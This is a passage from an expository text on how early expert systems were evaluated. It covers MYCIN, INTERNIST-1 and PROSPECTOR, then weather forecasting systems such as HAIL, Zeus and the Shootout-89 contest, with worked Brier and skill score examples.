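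This comparison probably overstates how well the judges did. They could have read the ten prescriptions before committing to their own recommendations, while the Stanford prescribers had no such list to remind them of possibilities. The comparison also leaves out nine of the judges' 80 recommendations, which matched none of the prescriptions and may well have included some unusual choices that the other judges would have rejected. The evidence supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for these ten patients about as well as a specialist, but not that it chose better than the experts.

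### Later outcome or expert opinion as the reference standard

A comparison with experts needs a reference standard against which to judge the advice. The meningitis study assessed the drugs by whether they covered the organism that the laboratory eventually identified and by whether the judges approved of them. These two standards gave different results for the three patients for whom MYCIN's advice did not win majority approval. Penicillin would have worked against the organism in all three, but at least half the judges considered it the wrong decision.

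The later outcome is a useful standard because it does not depend on what specialists believe. If they all hold the same mistaken view, a program built from their rules will contain the same error, and a panel of their colleagues will approve its answers. Of the two standards, only the outcome could show that a program is better than the best experts, because a judge who marks down every departure from standard practice will also mark down improvements.

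MYCIN's developers nevertheless preferred expert opinion for judging treatment decisions. They imagined a case in which MYCIN covers four likely organisms and the culture then grows a fifth, so rare that no expert had thought of it. It would be harsh to call the advice wrong, since nobody could have done better with the information available. Survival is weak evidence about a single decision, because patients with severe infections sometimes die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. A doctor can also do well on coverage of the organism by prescribing several drugs to everyone. Experts take account of the harm that unnecessary drugs can do and of the other organisms that might have been present.

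The objection to this is that when agreement among experts is as low as 0.591, the score depends heavily on who sits on the panel, as the gap between Stanford and outside judges in the second evaluation also suggests. *The Problem of Evaluation* adds that people usually recognise an expert by training, years of experience or publications, and seldom by measured performance. So if a program is called as good as an expert, we still know little about how often either is right.

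Choosing a standard is easier for diagnosis than for treatment. The patient already has the disease when the physician or program names it, and an operation or autopsy can often establish later what it was. Luck affects this finding much less than it affects whether the patient survives. INTERNIST-1's developers could therefore use established diagnoses as their standard, an option mostly unavailable to MYCIN's developers.

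### INTERNIST-1 on published hard cases

INTERNIST-1, written at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose patients across all of internal medicine. It used profiles of more than 500 diseases instead of if-then rules, and took 15 person-years to build. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program scored diseases. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings it could explain, up to 80 for a finding that occurs in no other disease. It lost up to 30 points for each expected finding that was absent, and up to 40 for each finding it left unexplained. The program settled on a disease when that disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or had no competitor. It then set aside the findings that disease explained and started again on the rest.

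Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each article, a physician called the discussant reasons through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The researchers used 19 cases, containing 43 major diagnoses, from 1969, a year they had not used while developing the program. They entered only the findings that the discussant had been given, and compared the program's diagnoses with those of the discussants and the hospital's own clinicians. When the program left a list of possible diseases unresolved, the correct disease counted as a tentative diagnosis only if it was at the top.

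| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. Most of the diagnoses the program missed were hard for people too, since the clinicians, the discussants or both also missed 11 of those 18.

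The most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one patient, INTERNIST-1 attributed low blood potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps bring on that disorder but does not result from it, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. Its disease profiles listed causes and consequences together, and once it had attributed the low potassium to the disorder, it did not investigate the finding further. Another patient had a mass pressing on the stomach. The program could not reason about anatomy and diagnosed a liver tumour, when the patient had pancreatitis.

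The selection of cases favours the program more than the table suggests. Miller and colleagues looked at 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. They reasoned that such cases would not be a fair test, since the program could not name a disease that was not in its knowledge base. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of major diagnoses. At 75 per cent, a patient with three major diagnoses has a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42 per cent chance of having all of them covered, which is close to the 19 of 42 cases (45 per cent) that were fully covered.

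Sorting patients this way is reasonable for a study of the program's reasoning, but a physician cannot do it without already knowing the diagnosis. If tested on all 42 cases, INTERNIST-1 would certainly have missed something important in at least 23. Miller and colleagues wrote that such cases should not be used to validate a program for clinical use, and that INTERNIST-1 was not yet reliable enough for that use.

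### PROSPECTOR and the geologist who designed its model

PROSPECTOR, from the research institute SRI International, advised geologists on whether a site was likely to contain ore. In *PROSPECTOR*, Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) described how the system represented models of ore deposits as networks of inference rules. In *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, Gaschnig (1980) tested the model for one type of sandstone uranium deposit before applying it to a survey for the US Department of Energy.

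Nobody had an objective measure of how well geologists judged such sites, so Gaschnig used the model's designer, Ruffin Rackley, as the reference standard. PROSPECTOR and Rackley each scored eight regions from -5 to 5, using the same answers to a questionnaire about the geology. The average difference was 0.69, or about 7 per cent of the scale. Gaschnig then compared their scores on 14 parts of the model for each region, including the overall score. The average difference over these 112 comparisons was 0.70, so the program usually reached Rackley's conclusions through the same intermediate judgements.

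These figures are less impressive than they sound. Rackley rated most of the regions highly, so a program that gave every region 4.55 would have been off by an average of 1.06. PROSPECTOR did distinguish the six better regions from the two poorer ones. But it scored all six between 4.13 and 4.40, while Rackley's scores for them ranged from 3.5 to 5. It also ranked the one he rated lowest of the six above two that he rated close to the maximum. The regions were also case studies that had been used to fine-tune the model.

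In an earlier paper, *Preliminary Performance Analysis of the PROSPECTOR Consultant System for Mineral Exploration*, Gaschnig described the purpose of such tests as measuring how well a model embodies its designer's intentions. This makes them closer to verification than to validation. If Rackley was wrong about where uranium occurs, a perfect score would mean that PROSPECTOR had reproduced his errors.

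*Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (Yadrick, 1986) compared another part of PROSPECTOR, its method of combining uncertain evidence, with probability theory. On computer-generated networks, the method was generally accurate when the problems fitted its assumptions, although its accuracy fell on some of those problems too. This study did not test PROSPECTOR's geological knowledge either.

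Drilling can test whether PROSPECTOR is right about the geology. The Christian Science Monitor's *High-tech 'prospector' breaks new ground in computer technology* reported that the program had located a previously unknown deposit of molybdenum, a metal used in steel, near Mount Tolman in Washington State. Because nobody knew the answer beforehand, this discovery provides evidence that agreement with Rackley could not. But a single success does not show how often the program was right. Estimating that would require drilling results from every site it had recommended and from some it had rejected.

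### Four diagnostic programs in 1994

By the 1990s physicians could buy diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested four of them: Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The test was much larger than earlier ones, and the programs' developers did not choose the cases. Each program received the findings in its developer's own vocabulary and ranked possible diagnoses. The experts made their own lists for comparison.

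The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and no program was best on every measure. On average, each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. Only 19 to 37 per cent of the programs' suggestions were relevant, but each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

The scoring rules behind the 0.52 to 0.71 and INTERNIST-1's 25 out of 43 (0.58) may have differed, so the similar figures are weak evidence that little had changed in twelve years. *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996) reports seven scores for the same 105 cases. One recorded whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list, and another recorded whether the program's knowledge base contained the disease at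 all, so a reader could see how much of a program's failure came from missing knowledge. Miller and colleagues gave credit only when the correct diagnosis came first, which is a harder test, but they had removed every case with a disease missing from their program's knowledge base.

Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Two useful ideas per case could help a specialist with a puzzling patient, but a less experienced doctor would find it harder to pick them out of a mostly irrelevant list.

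### The stages after a successful comparison

*The Problem of Evaluation* places comparisons like these in a sequence of nine stages:

1. Design the system, state its long-range goals and decide how to measure success.
2. Build a prototype to show that the design is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases, with comments from experts and future users.
4. Formally evaluate the quality of its advice.
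5. Formally evaluate whether users find it acceptable.
6. Run it for an extended period in one working setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that other places can run it.
9. Release it generally, with firm plans for maintaining and updating it.

Many systems never got past the third stage. In the early 1980s the MYCIN team named only its own program and PROSPECTOR as the main examples of the fourth, and knew of essentially no system that had been formally evaluated at the fifth. MYCIN itself never entered routine use. The order of the stages is practical because, if users reject a system whose advice has already proved good, the developers can look for the cause in the wording of the questions, the keyboard or the time the system takes.

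That reasoning assumes that the advice stays as good when ordinary users supply the facts. In the meningitis study, a physician had already examined the patient, and someone had organized the findings into a clear summary. INTERNIST-1 required users to describe a patient with its own vocabulary of about 3,550 findings, and a user who picked the wrong term would have described the patient incorrectly. MYCIN could tolerate some missing facts. One patient had purpura, a purple rash that points to meningococcal meningitis. Yu and colleagues reported that MYCIN would have treated for that disease even if the user had overlooked the rash, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested it. But this was one missing fact in one case, and they did not have ordinary physicians enter the same patients to see how much the advice varied.

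Gaschnig did something close to this in his uranium survey. Several geologists independently filled in the questionnaire for five new regions. For four regions, PROSPECTOR's scores differed by no more than 1.1 points between geologists. For the fifth, Northwest Gillette, one geologist's answers gave a score of about 3.6 and another's gave 0.1, so the region was rated promising or neutral depending on who answered. Gaschnig had also found that changing the certainty of the inputs by 10 per cent changed the result by only 1.2 per cent. Small errors in the answers therefore had little effect on the score, but geologists could disagree about the geology by much more than that. He could trace the disagreement to a few sections of the model, so the geologists would at least know what to discuss.

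These studies also did not test patient outcomes. MYCIN advised on the ten meningitis patients after their treatment, so its advice could not affect them. Yu and colleagues listed the effect on patient care as an open question, along with cost, legal implications and whether physicians would accept the program. Measuring that effect would require comparing patients whose doctors had the program with patients whose doctors did not. A program might improve care without matching a specialist if it caught the few errors its users were likely to make.

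The evaluation also lacked time pressure. The Stanford prescribers had no deadline and could look anything up, whereas a doctor with a real meningitis patient has to start treatment quickly, often at night and with other patients waiting. Time pressure could favour the program, because a tired doctor might forget to consider tuberculosis and the program would not. It could also make the program impractical, since a doctor had to answer dozens of questions at a terminal before getting any advice, and the evaluation did not measure how long this took.

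## Forecasts scored against the weather

Weather forecasting has a reference standard that MYCIN's evaluators lacked. If a program gives a 60 per cent chance of hail this afternoon, people can find out by evening whether it hailed. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, whereas treatment changes what happens to a patient, so nobody sees what would have happened without it. New cases also arrive every day, and researchers can score a program and a meteorologist on the same afternoons.

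In the 1980s and early 1990s, several groups used this advantage to test rule-based systems. HAIL forecast hail from radar, WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms, Zeus forecast fog at military airfields, and the Army's TIPS forecast thunderstorms. Many of the scores were modest, and for a time at least one system did much worse than a daily forecast of the historical average.

### What makes the weather hard to score

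Severe weather is rare, so the percentage of correct forecasts is nearly useless as a measure. Dyer and Freeman (1989), in *Rule-Based Systems for Visibility Forecasts*, evaluated Zeus for the US Air Force. In 80 to 85 per cent of the test cases at Seymour-Johnson, an air base in North Carolina, the forecast was for good visibility and the visibility stayed good, even though the tests were in the fog season. A forecaster who always said "no fog" would have been right in at least 80 per cent of cases while missing every fog.

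Hail is also difficult to score because it often falls on a small area where there may be nobody to see it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of hail on ten afternoons, and hail falls on six of them. If half the hailstorms pass over empty country, the records show hail on only three afternoons. The other three are wrongly counted as false alarms, and the forecaster looks badly overconfident. Collecting more reports helps, but some hail will still be missed. Adams-Selin evaluated hail forecasts at a testbed of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, from 2019 to 2021. Participants compared two ways of scoring the forecasts at three scales of space and time, and the results supported using more than one method.

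Many expert systems also gave their forecasts in categories such as "hail likely", which can't be scored until someone assigns each category a probability. If an analyst reads "likely" as 90 per cent when hail follows half the time, the program gets a poor score for a number it never produced. The analyst can avoid this by basing each probability on how often hail followed that category in past cases. This is fair as long as the test uses different cases.

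### The Brier score and the skill score

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, the scorer takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and larger numbers are worse:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability - outcome)²

A Brier score means little alone, because low scores are easy to get when the event is rare. The skill score therefore compares it with the Brier score of a simple reference forecast, usually the climatology forecast, which gives the historical frequency of the event every day:

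skill score = 1 - (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the reference)

In an invented run of ten afternoons, hail falls on two. A constant forecast of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 on four afternoons, including both with hail, and 0.1 on the other six. Her Brier score is 0.11, so her skill relative to the constant forecast is 1 - 0.11/0.16 = 0.31.

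Suppose she had picked out the same four afternoons but given each a probability of 0.9. Her Brier score would have been 0.17 and her skill -0.06. She would have known just as much about which afternoons were dangerous, but she would have scored worse than someone who forecast 0.2 every day.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1988 how to separate these two things. When the reference is the frequency of the event in the test cases themselves, the skill score splits into three terms:

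skill = r² - (r - s_f/s_o)² - ((m_f - m_o)/s_o)²

Here r is the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes, s_f and s_o are their standard deviations, and m_f and m_o are their means. The first term measures how well the forecasts distinguish occasions when the event happens from those when it does not. The second penalizes probabilities that vary too much or too little for the amount the forecaster knows. The third penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low on average.

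For the forecaster who gave 0.6, the terms are 0.375 - 0 - 0.063 = 0.31. For the same forecaster giving 0.9, they are 0.375 - 0.135 - 0.303 = -0.06. The first term is unchanged, so her loss of skill comes entirely from poor calibration. She could correct this without learning any more meteorology, by saying 0.5 whenever she wants to say 0.9.

### HAIL, seven meteorologists and a weighted sum

Stewart, Moninger and colleagues used this decomposition in *Analysis of Expert Judgment in a Hail Forecasting Experiment* (1989). They compared HAIL, an expert system with 250 rules, with seven meteorologists and with very simple mathematical models. The forecasts were for hail of any size and for severe hail, based on 75 radar scans of storms.

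One of the meteorologists, forecaster A, had this result for any hail:

0.233 - 0.079 - 0.108 = 0.046

A skill of 0.046 is barely better than always forecasting the average frequency of hail. But the first term corresponds to a correlation of 0.48, so forecaster A could tell the more dangerous scans from the less dangerous ones to a useful degree. The two penalties removed four-fifths of the potential skill. The larger one, 0.108, arose because the average forecast was too far from the actual frequency of hail. That frequency is hard to judge from scans that a researcher has selected. A forecaster at work would have known the season and seen how often recent storms had produced hail.

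HAIL's forecasts had a correlation of 0.38 with any hail and 0.41 with severe hail. Squaring these gives the most skill the system could have had with perfect calibration, about 0.14 for any hail and 0.17 for severe hail. Forecaster A's limit for any hail was 0.233. The gap between HAIL and Forecaster A is uncertain, because a correlation of 0.38 from 75 independent cases has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.17 to 0.56, and scans of the same storm would not be independent.

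HAIL's output came in categories, which the researchers converted to probabilities using past frequencies. The calibration table showed that hail was no more frequent after the top category than after the middle ones, so the rules meant to separate the most threatening storms from the moderately threatening ones were ineffective. Users would have gained nothing by waiting for the strongest warning before taking special precautions.

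The data behind that table also included the 75 test scans, so HAIL's probabilities were partly fitted to the outcomes they were meant to predict. The meteorologists did not have this advantage. Such overlap tends to make results look better than they would on new storms, yet even with it HAIL did not stand out.

The simple models were weighted sums, which multiply each of a few radar measurements by a fixed weight and add the products. They matched the meteorologists' forecasts more closely than HAIL did, even for the expert whose knowledge had gone into HAIL's rules. They also captured most of the meteorologists' forecasting skill.

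A short sum imitated the expert's forecasts better than the 250 rules the developers had written from his account of his reasoning, which is awkward for anyone who builds expert systems from interviews. The expert may not have forecast in the way he described, or he may have used conditions and exceptions that cancelled out or seldom applied, leaving something close to a sum. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The comparison was also uneven, because researchers normally choose the weights of such a model to fit the forecasts it has to imitate, while HAIL's rules were written from interviews, without using those forecasts.

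### Shootout-89

The hail experiment used selected scans and one expert system. In the summer of 1989, NOAA's Forecast Systems Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, ran a larger test in which competing systems forecast each day's storms before they happened. Moninger, Flueck and colleagues described the design while the experiment was under way, in *SHOOTOUT-89, A Comparative Evaluation of Knowledge-based Systems that Forecast Severe Weather* (written in June 1989, reissued in 2013). They wanted to see how the systems handled whatever weather occurred. Such tests are still needed. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, observed that researchers had done only limited evaluation of today's machine-learned weather models in operational settings.

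Six systems took part. In their later paper of the same title, Lampru, Bullas and colleagues (1991) classed three of the six as traditional expert systems (KASSPr, CONVEX and WILLARD in the table).

| System | Method | What the operator supplied |
|---|---|---|
| KASSPr | Forward-chaining rules from a Canadian severe-weather expert | Forecast positions of fronts, troughs and ridges, drawn on the screen |
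| CONVEX | Backward-chaining rules from a forecaster experienced with severe storms | Answers to several questions about the large-scale weather |
| WILLARD | About 30 modules, each with a rule derived from examples and then edited by hand | Answers to as many as 40 questions |
| OCI | A weighted sum with added rules for conditions that suppress storms | Surface, weather-balloon and computer-model data |
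| GOPAD | Statistical comparison with past days | Surface and weather-balloon data |
| ALPS | A weighted sum of six variables | Some values read from the morning balloon data |

On weekdays from mid-May to mid-August, the operators ran the systems in the morning and mostly finished by about 11:15. Each system gave the probabilities of three kinds of weather between 1 p.m. and 8 p.m. in four regions of northeastern Colorado, except that WILLARD gave a single forecast for the whole area and OCI left out one region. Severe weather meant hail at least three-quarters of an inch across, winds of at least 50 knots, or a tornado. Significant weather meant smaller hail down to a quarter of an inch, winds of 35 to 49 knots, very heavy rain, or a funnel cloud. Anything less was nonsignificant. At about 11:25 the organisers presented the forecasts and the previous day's results to 20 or 30 research meteorologists.

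The organisers needed a full-time coordinator to find out what weather had occurred. When radar suggested a serious storm, the coordinator telephoned observers in its path, and made more calls on later days. The organisers also arranged help from police and fire stations, highway crews and amateur radio operators, and recruited about 30 people to keep daily records. Automatic stations measured wind and rain at a few points, and meteorologists sometimes chased storms by car.

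Even so, Moninger and colleagues did not expect the reports to be good enough to separate severe from merely significant weather, or to score forecasts for the mountain region at all. The search method could also have affected the scores, because the coordinator looked hardest where radar showed something. A storm that looked weak on radar but dropped hail was therefore more likely to go unrecorded. This would have slightly favored a system that relied on the same signs as the coordinator.

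After 32 days, the organisers calculated skill scores for significant or severe weather, using its summer frequency as the reference. Two of the six systems scored up to 0.36, and the worst scored -0.50. All six did worst in the region that includes metropolitan Denver. Missing reports probably don't explain this, because many people were there to see the hail.

The systems' early lead did not last. The final summary in *Shootout-89* (Moninger, 1989) reported that they generally had about the same skill as the climatology forecast, which uses historical averages, and a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather will stay as it has been. Moninger called the forecasting problem difficult, which is fair, since the systems had to say by late morning which part of a small area would have a storm that afternoon or evening.

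Those scores understate how much information some of the systems' forecasts contained. The two systems that appeared best at telling significant from nonsignificant weather were both traditional expert systems. Forecaster A's results showed that a forecaster can discriminate well and still have almost no skill if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Recalibrating the two systems after a summer in Colorado might have improved their skill, but testing that fairly would have taken another summer.

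With only one summer of data, Moninger also could not tell how much of the discrimination came from the knowledge bases and how much from the operators. Both systems required the operator to make fairly sophisticated meteorological judgements. Someone who has drawn the expected positions of the fronts on a screen has already done a good part of the forecasting. The organisers had planned to check for an "operator effect", in which different people using the same data would get different forecasts from the same system.

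The systems were generally easy to operate, but operators needed very different amounts of meteorological knowledge because the developers had designed the systems for different workplaces. This matters when comparing their scores. A system that a technician can run might be worth having in a small weather office even if it is no better than climatology at picking out storms in Colorado, but one that needs an experienced severe-storm forecaster has to improve on that forecaster's unaided predictions.

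Shootout-89 did not answer that last question, because Moninger and colleagues chose not to compare the systems' skill scores with those of official forecasts. Their main reasons were that the reports of actual weather were unreliable and the experiment was exploratory. A second round, Shootout-91, followed. According to NOAA's archive description, the researchers compared the systems with one another and with human forecasters, and the 1991 data include a record of each day's weather. But the description gives no scores and places both experiments in Oklahoma, so it is weak evidence even for how the researchers made the comparison.

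### Zeus and the forecasters who typed in the answers

The operator's influence is clearer in Zeus. A contractor, GEOMET, built it between December 1985 and December 1986 for three bases near the East Coast: Dover in Delaware, and Seymour-Johnson and Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Each version had just over 200 rules, taken from interviews with local forecasters. The rules covered radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools on a clear night, and advective fog, which forms when the wind brings moist air over a colder surface.

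Dyer and Freeman scored Zeus with the critical success index (CSI), which leaves out the many occasions when nobody forecast fog and none came:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

They compared it with forecasters working without the system at Seymour-Johnson and at the National Weather Service in nearby Raleigh. The skill scores in the table come from GEOMET's tests of visibility categories, so they are not directly comparable with those from Shootout-89.

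| Forecasts | CSI | Skill score | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, Seymour-Johnson | 0.26 | 0.23 | 27 |
| Forecasters, Raleigh | 0.35 | 0.24 | 40 |
| Zeus, Seymour-Johnson | 0.40 | 0.46 | 21 |
| Zeus, Dover | 0.22 | 0.16 | 9 |
| Zeus, Fort Bragg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Zeus, all three bases | 0.29 | 0.35 | 34 |

Zeus appears to have beaten the forecasters at Seymour-Johnson comfortably, but the scores are based on very few cases. They are consistent with 8 hits in 21 cases for Zeus and 7 in 27 for the forecasters. (8/21 is 0.38, which Dyer and Freeman report elsewhere for the same base.) With three fewer hits, Zeus would have been slightly behind. For the three bases combined, Zeus had a lower CSI than the Raleigh forecasters.

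In 1988 Dyer and Freeman tested the Seymour-Johnson version of Zeus on 30 more nights. Fog reduced visibility enough to count as an event on 26 of them. Zeus forecast 11 of these events and gave one false alarm, for a CSI of 11/27, or 0.41. Visibility fell below a mile on 15 of the 26 nights, and on 8 of those Zeus forecast good visibility.

Dyer and Freeman concluded that Zeus could be a viable aid to forecasters. The test is weaker evidence for this than the match with the earlier 0.40 suggests, because it included only nights that were followed by fog of some kind. False alarms were therefore almost impossible, and forecasting low visibility every night would have given a CSI of 26/30, or 0.87. They chose these nights deliberately to study Zeus's tendency to miss fog, and the test is useful for that, but it cannot show whether the forecasts were good overall.

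The inputs mattered at least as much as the choice of nights. Users of Zeus had to make some predictions themselves, such as whether a low-pressure area would deepen over the next four hours. Many wrong fog forecasts became right when someone reran the program with the weather pattern that had actually occurred. At Dover the skill score was 0.16 in live use and averaged 0.55 with archived data. The difference was smaller at Seymour-Johnson, where the forecasters seemed to be better and more used to computers. Dyer and Freeman noted the irony that the people best able to answer the program's questions needed it least.

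Some users also entered false data. Zeus automatically forecast no fog if the dewpoint at sunset (a measure of the moisture in the air) was below 39°F, so forecasters who expected fog always entered a higher figure. Another rule excluded fog after a sunny day, typically one with more than six hours of sunshine, but weather records often showed ten hours of sunshine before a foggy night. Senior forecasters thought the rule might hold in summer but not in autumn, and users avoided it by entering fewer than six hours. Zeus also used the hours of sunshine to calculate when the fog would form, so the false entries made the forecast time unreliable.

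In these cases the forecaster had already decided that there would be fog, and the score counted that decision as the system's. The false entries also hid faults in the rules. Dyer and Freeman found some of them only by checking every combination of true and false conditions. For example, with the same data, Zeus could forecast thick fog at 8 p.m. and produce no forecast at 11:30 p.m., because nobody had written rules for the later hours. ONCOCIN's checker looked for such gaps.

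Scoring can show that a system often misses fog, but not why. Forecasters who knew the base explained to the evaluators that Zeus's questions covered rain that afternoon but not ground still soaked from earlier in the week. Zeus also had no way to use one of the forecasters' most reliable signs, a radar distortion that shows moist air trapped near the surface.

### Moving the rules to another place

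An organisation with many weather stations cannot practically interview experts at each one, so Dyer and Freeman tried moving the Seymour-Johnson rules to Shaw, an air base in South Carolina about 280 kilometres to the southwest. They counted the system as adaptable if they could change the rules without another long round of interviews and without making the scores significantly worse.

The researchers first sorted the rules by type. Ten common-sense rules, such as when it is day, and 20 programming devices could transfer to Shaw unchanged. Another 74 rules, on large-scale features such as areas of high pressure, could also stay the same as long as each position was relative to the station, because both bases have the Atlantic to the east and the Appalachians to the west. The 32 rules on how radiation fog forms and clears needed little change. The most local rules concerned advective fog,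 and 14 of these set which wind directions could bring or prevent it. The researchers worked out new directions for Shaw from topographical maps, without interviewing anyone there. They also replaced the surrounding weather stations with others in equivalent positions.

The CSI was 0.52 at Shaw and 0.38 at Seymour-Johnson. Dyer and Freeman did not claim that Zeus had improved, because the samples were too small for a significance test. The comparison also favours Shaw, where all the data were archived and they used later observations to answer Zeus's questions about the future. At Seymour-Johnson, forecasters had supplied some of the answers during live use. The higher score at Shaw could mean that the rules transferred well, or only that the answers were better.

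The three original versions of Zeus had the same structure and differed mainly in which surrounding stations they used, yet Zeus did far better at Seymour-Johnson than at Fort Bragg, in the same state. The bases defined low visibility differently, their users differed in ability, and Fort Bragg had only four cases. Any of these could explain the gap even if Fort Bragg's rules were no worse.

Steve Zubrick first built WILLARD at the Radian Corporation to forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States, and he continued evaluating it after he joined the National Weather Service. Its forecasts followed the style of the national outlooks that government forecasters issued three times a day. Those outlooks cover a large area, so a successful forecast picks out the right part of several states. For Shootout-89, WILLARD received new rules for shorter-range forecasts, based on the practice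 of the Denver office. The version that ran in Colorado was therefore partly a new system, and its results there could not show how the original rules would have done.

OCI's developers had tailored it to Colorado but claimed that others could modify it for any climate, because it relied on general principles of how storms form. The analogue system, GOPAD, was retuned for the contest with three years of local data. Retuning with data takes less expert time than new interviews but requires existing local records.

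The Army tested TIPS at 14 sites, far more than Zeus had. A test on this scale can begin to separate the effect of the rules from that of one good office or one unusual season, but only if each site's scores are shown, because an average could hide several results like Fort Bragg's.

The Army later developed a statistical index that gives the percentage chance of a thunderstorm within 100 kilometres of a weather-balloon station over 12 hours. It intended the index for regions with few data. In *Comparisons and Verification of an Automated Thunderstorm Potential Index Output*, Knapp, Barker and colleagues compared the index's output with products that forecasters had prepared by hand. Such an index needs no local expert, but it still has to be checked wherever storms form differently.

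Despite the good score at Shaw, Dyer and Freeman concluded that the Air Force needed a different design. Zeus's rules followed the habits of particular forecasters too closely, and adapting them to a base with different moisture sources and hills would have taken much more rewriting. They proposed a knowledge base in four layers. The bottom layer would hold physical principles, such as that air cooled to its dewpoint produces condensation, and the second would hold the effects of different kinds of region. Each air base would then add a layer for its own topography and climate and another for its forecasters' rules of thumb. An Air Force meteorologist sent somewhere with no records could start with the bottom two layers.

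A system called Itasca followed a similar idea. Jasperson, Venne and Peterson (1992), in *A Single-Station Forecasting Model*, designed it for any mid-latitude station that had lost outside contact and had only its own observations. It used physical relationships instead of station-specific rules and made hourly forecasts of several variables. It is the best-motivated attempt at portable rules, but a lack of suitable data limited the testing, so there is little evidence that it works. Jasperson and Venne (1987), in *A Single-Station Weather Forecasting Expert System*, had even less evidence for an earlier prototype, which they developed from a four-day case study with a single expert. They reported that its results were very similar to the expert's, but saw no reason to score it against the weather at such an early stage.

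A developer could get the rules running at a new base fairly quickly. It is still unknown whether they forecast as well there, because no test used the same kind of input at both places and also had enough cases to detect a moderate loss of skill.

### Did a weighted sum make the rules unnecessary?

If a short sum imitates an expert better than 250 rules do, the rules may be unnecessary. ALPS was an attempt to do without them. Its developers, Tom Stewart and Cynthia Lusk, used six variables, including wind shear, humidity and the buoyancy of the air. They needed meteorological expertise only to choose the variables, estimate the weights and calibrate the output.

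Their argument drew on psychology research in which weighted sums had repeatedly outperformed the experts they were modelled on. This tends to happen when the outcome is very uncertain, the variables overlap and each one always pushes the forecast in the same direction. An expert may weigh humidity heavily on Monday and lightly on Tuesday for no good reason, whereas a sum always gives it the same weight. When two variables overlap, an error in the weight of one does little harm because the other carries much of the same information. Storm forecasting seems to fit these conditions well.

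A sum also avoids the abrupt changes that the Zeus forecasters disliked. Under the dewpoint rule, 38°F meant no fog and 40°F left fog possible, whereas in a sum those two degrees would have changed the forecast only slightly. The users at Seymour-Johnson were in effect replacing a hard limit with their own judgement of how much a near miss should count. Dyer and Freeman recommended something like certainty factors, which could have softened the limits, but they expected that finding the right values might take endless adjustment.

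The first argument for rules is that some conditions are necessary, however favourable the others are. Suppose a system scores moisture, instability and wind shear from 0 to 4 points each, and forecasts a storm at 7 points or more. A day with no useful moisture but full marks for the other two gets 8 points, so the system forecasts a storm in air too dry to produce one. A single rule requiring enough moisture prevents this mistake. KASSPr checked that a few necessary conditions were all met before it considered anything else.

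Supporters of weighted sums can reply that such days may be rare, and that a forecaster can reject them at a glance. Developers can also add one rule to a sum without writing 250 rules. OCI's developers combined a weighted sum with rules for conditions that might suppress a storm. They had first tried to find a good regression equation, but they had too little data for the number of possible predictors, so they set the weights by judgement. An expert can write a rule about something that has happened only twice, which is too few cases for a statistical model.

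Rules can also help the user see where a forecast came from. The organisers of Shootout-89 found it useful to display CONVEX's rules on days when it disagreed with most of the other systems. This benefit depends on how the developers write the rules. A forecaster who asked Zeus for its reasons could get a rule whose conditions included "Dummy-1a is set" and "AF intensity flag is set". To find out what these meant, the forecaster might have to trace four or five more rules, and Dyer and Freeman remained confused even after studying the program at leisure. A sum that lists six variables and the contribution of each is easier to read, though it gives no physical reason for the weights.

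The best evidence for the rules is that two traditional expert systems appeared to discriminate better than the other entries in Shootout-89, including ALPS. This result is hard to interpret because operators typed their own judgements into those systems. A direct test would have fed an operator's answers to both the expert system and a weighted sum, then compared their forecasts for the same afternoons. If the weighted sum had done equally well, the operator would deserve most of the credit. The hail experiment came closer to such a test because everyone started from the same radar scans, and the rules showed no advantage there.

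For forecasts made from a handful of measurements, the evidence favours trying a weighted sum first and adding rules only where they improve the score. This evidence does not extend to tasks such as XCON's, where the program has to put together a valid arrangement of computer parts rather than predict a single quantity.

Forecasting has since moved towards models that learn more complicated patterns from past weather. *The 2008 Artificial Intelligence Competition*, by Lakshmanan, Ebert and Haupt, describes a contest to classify storms from radar data. Three of the seven entries beat a baseline decision tree, a set of branching if-then tests. Hill reports in *AI and Applications to Hazardous Weather Forecasting* that learned models now in operation have more skill relative to climatology than the corresponding human outlooks, particularly three or more days ahead. One method he discusses,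 the random forest, combines many decision trees. Unlike a plain sum, it can represent a necessary condition such as moisture. An algorithm finds these conditions in past weather, so nobody has to interview a forecaster.

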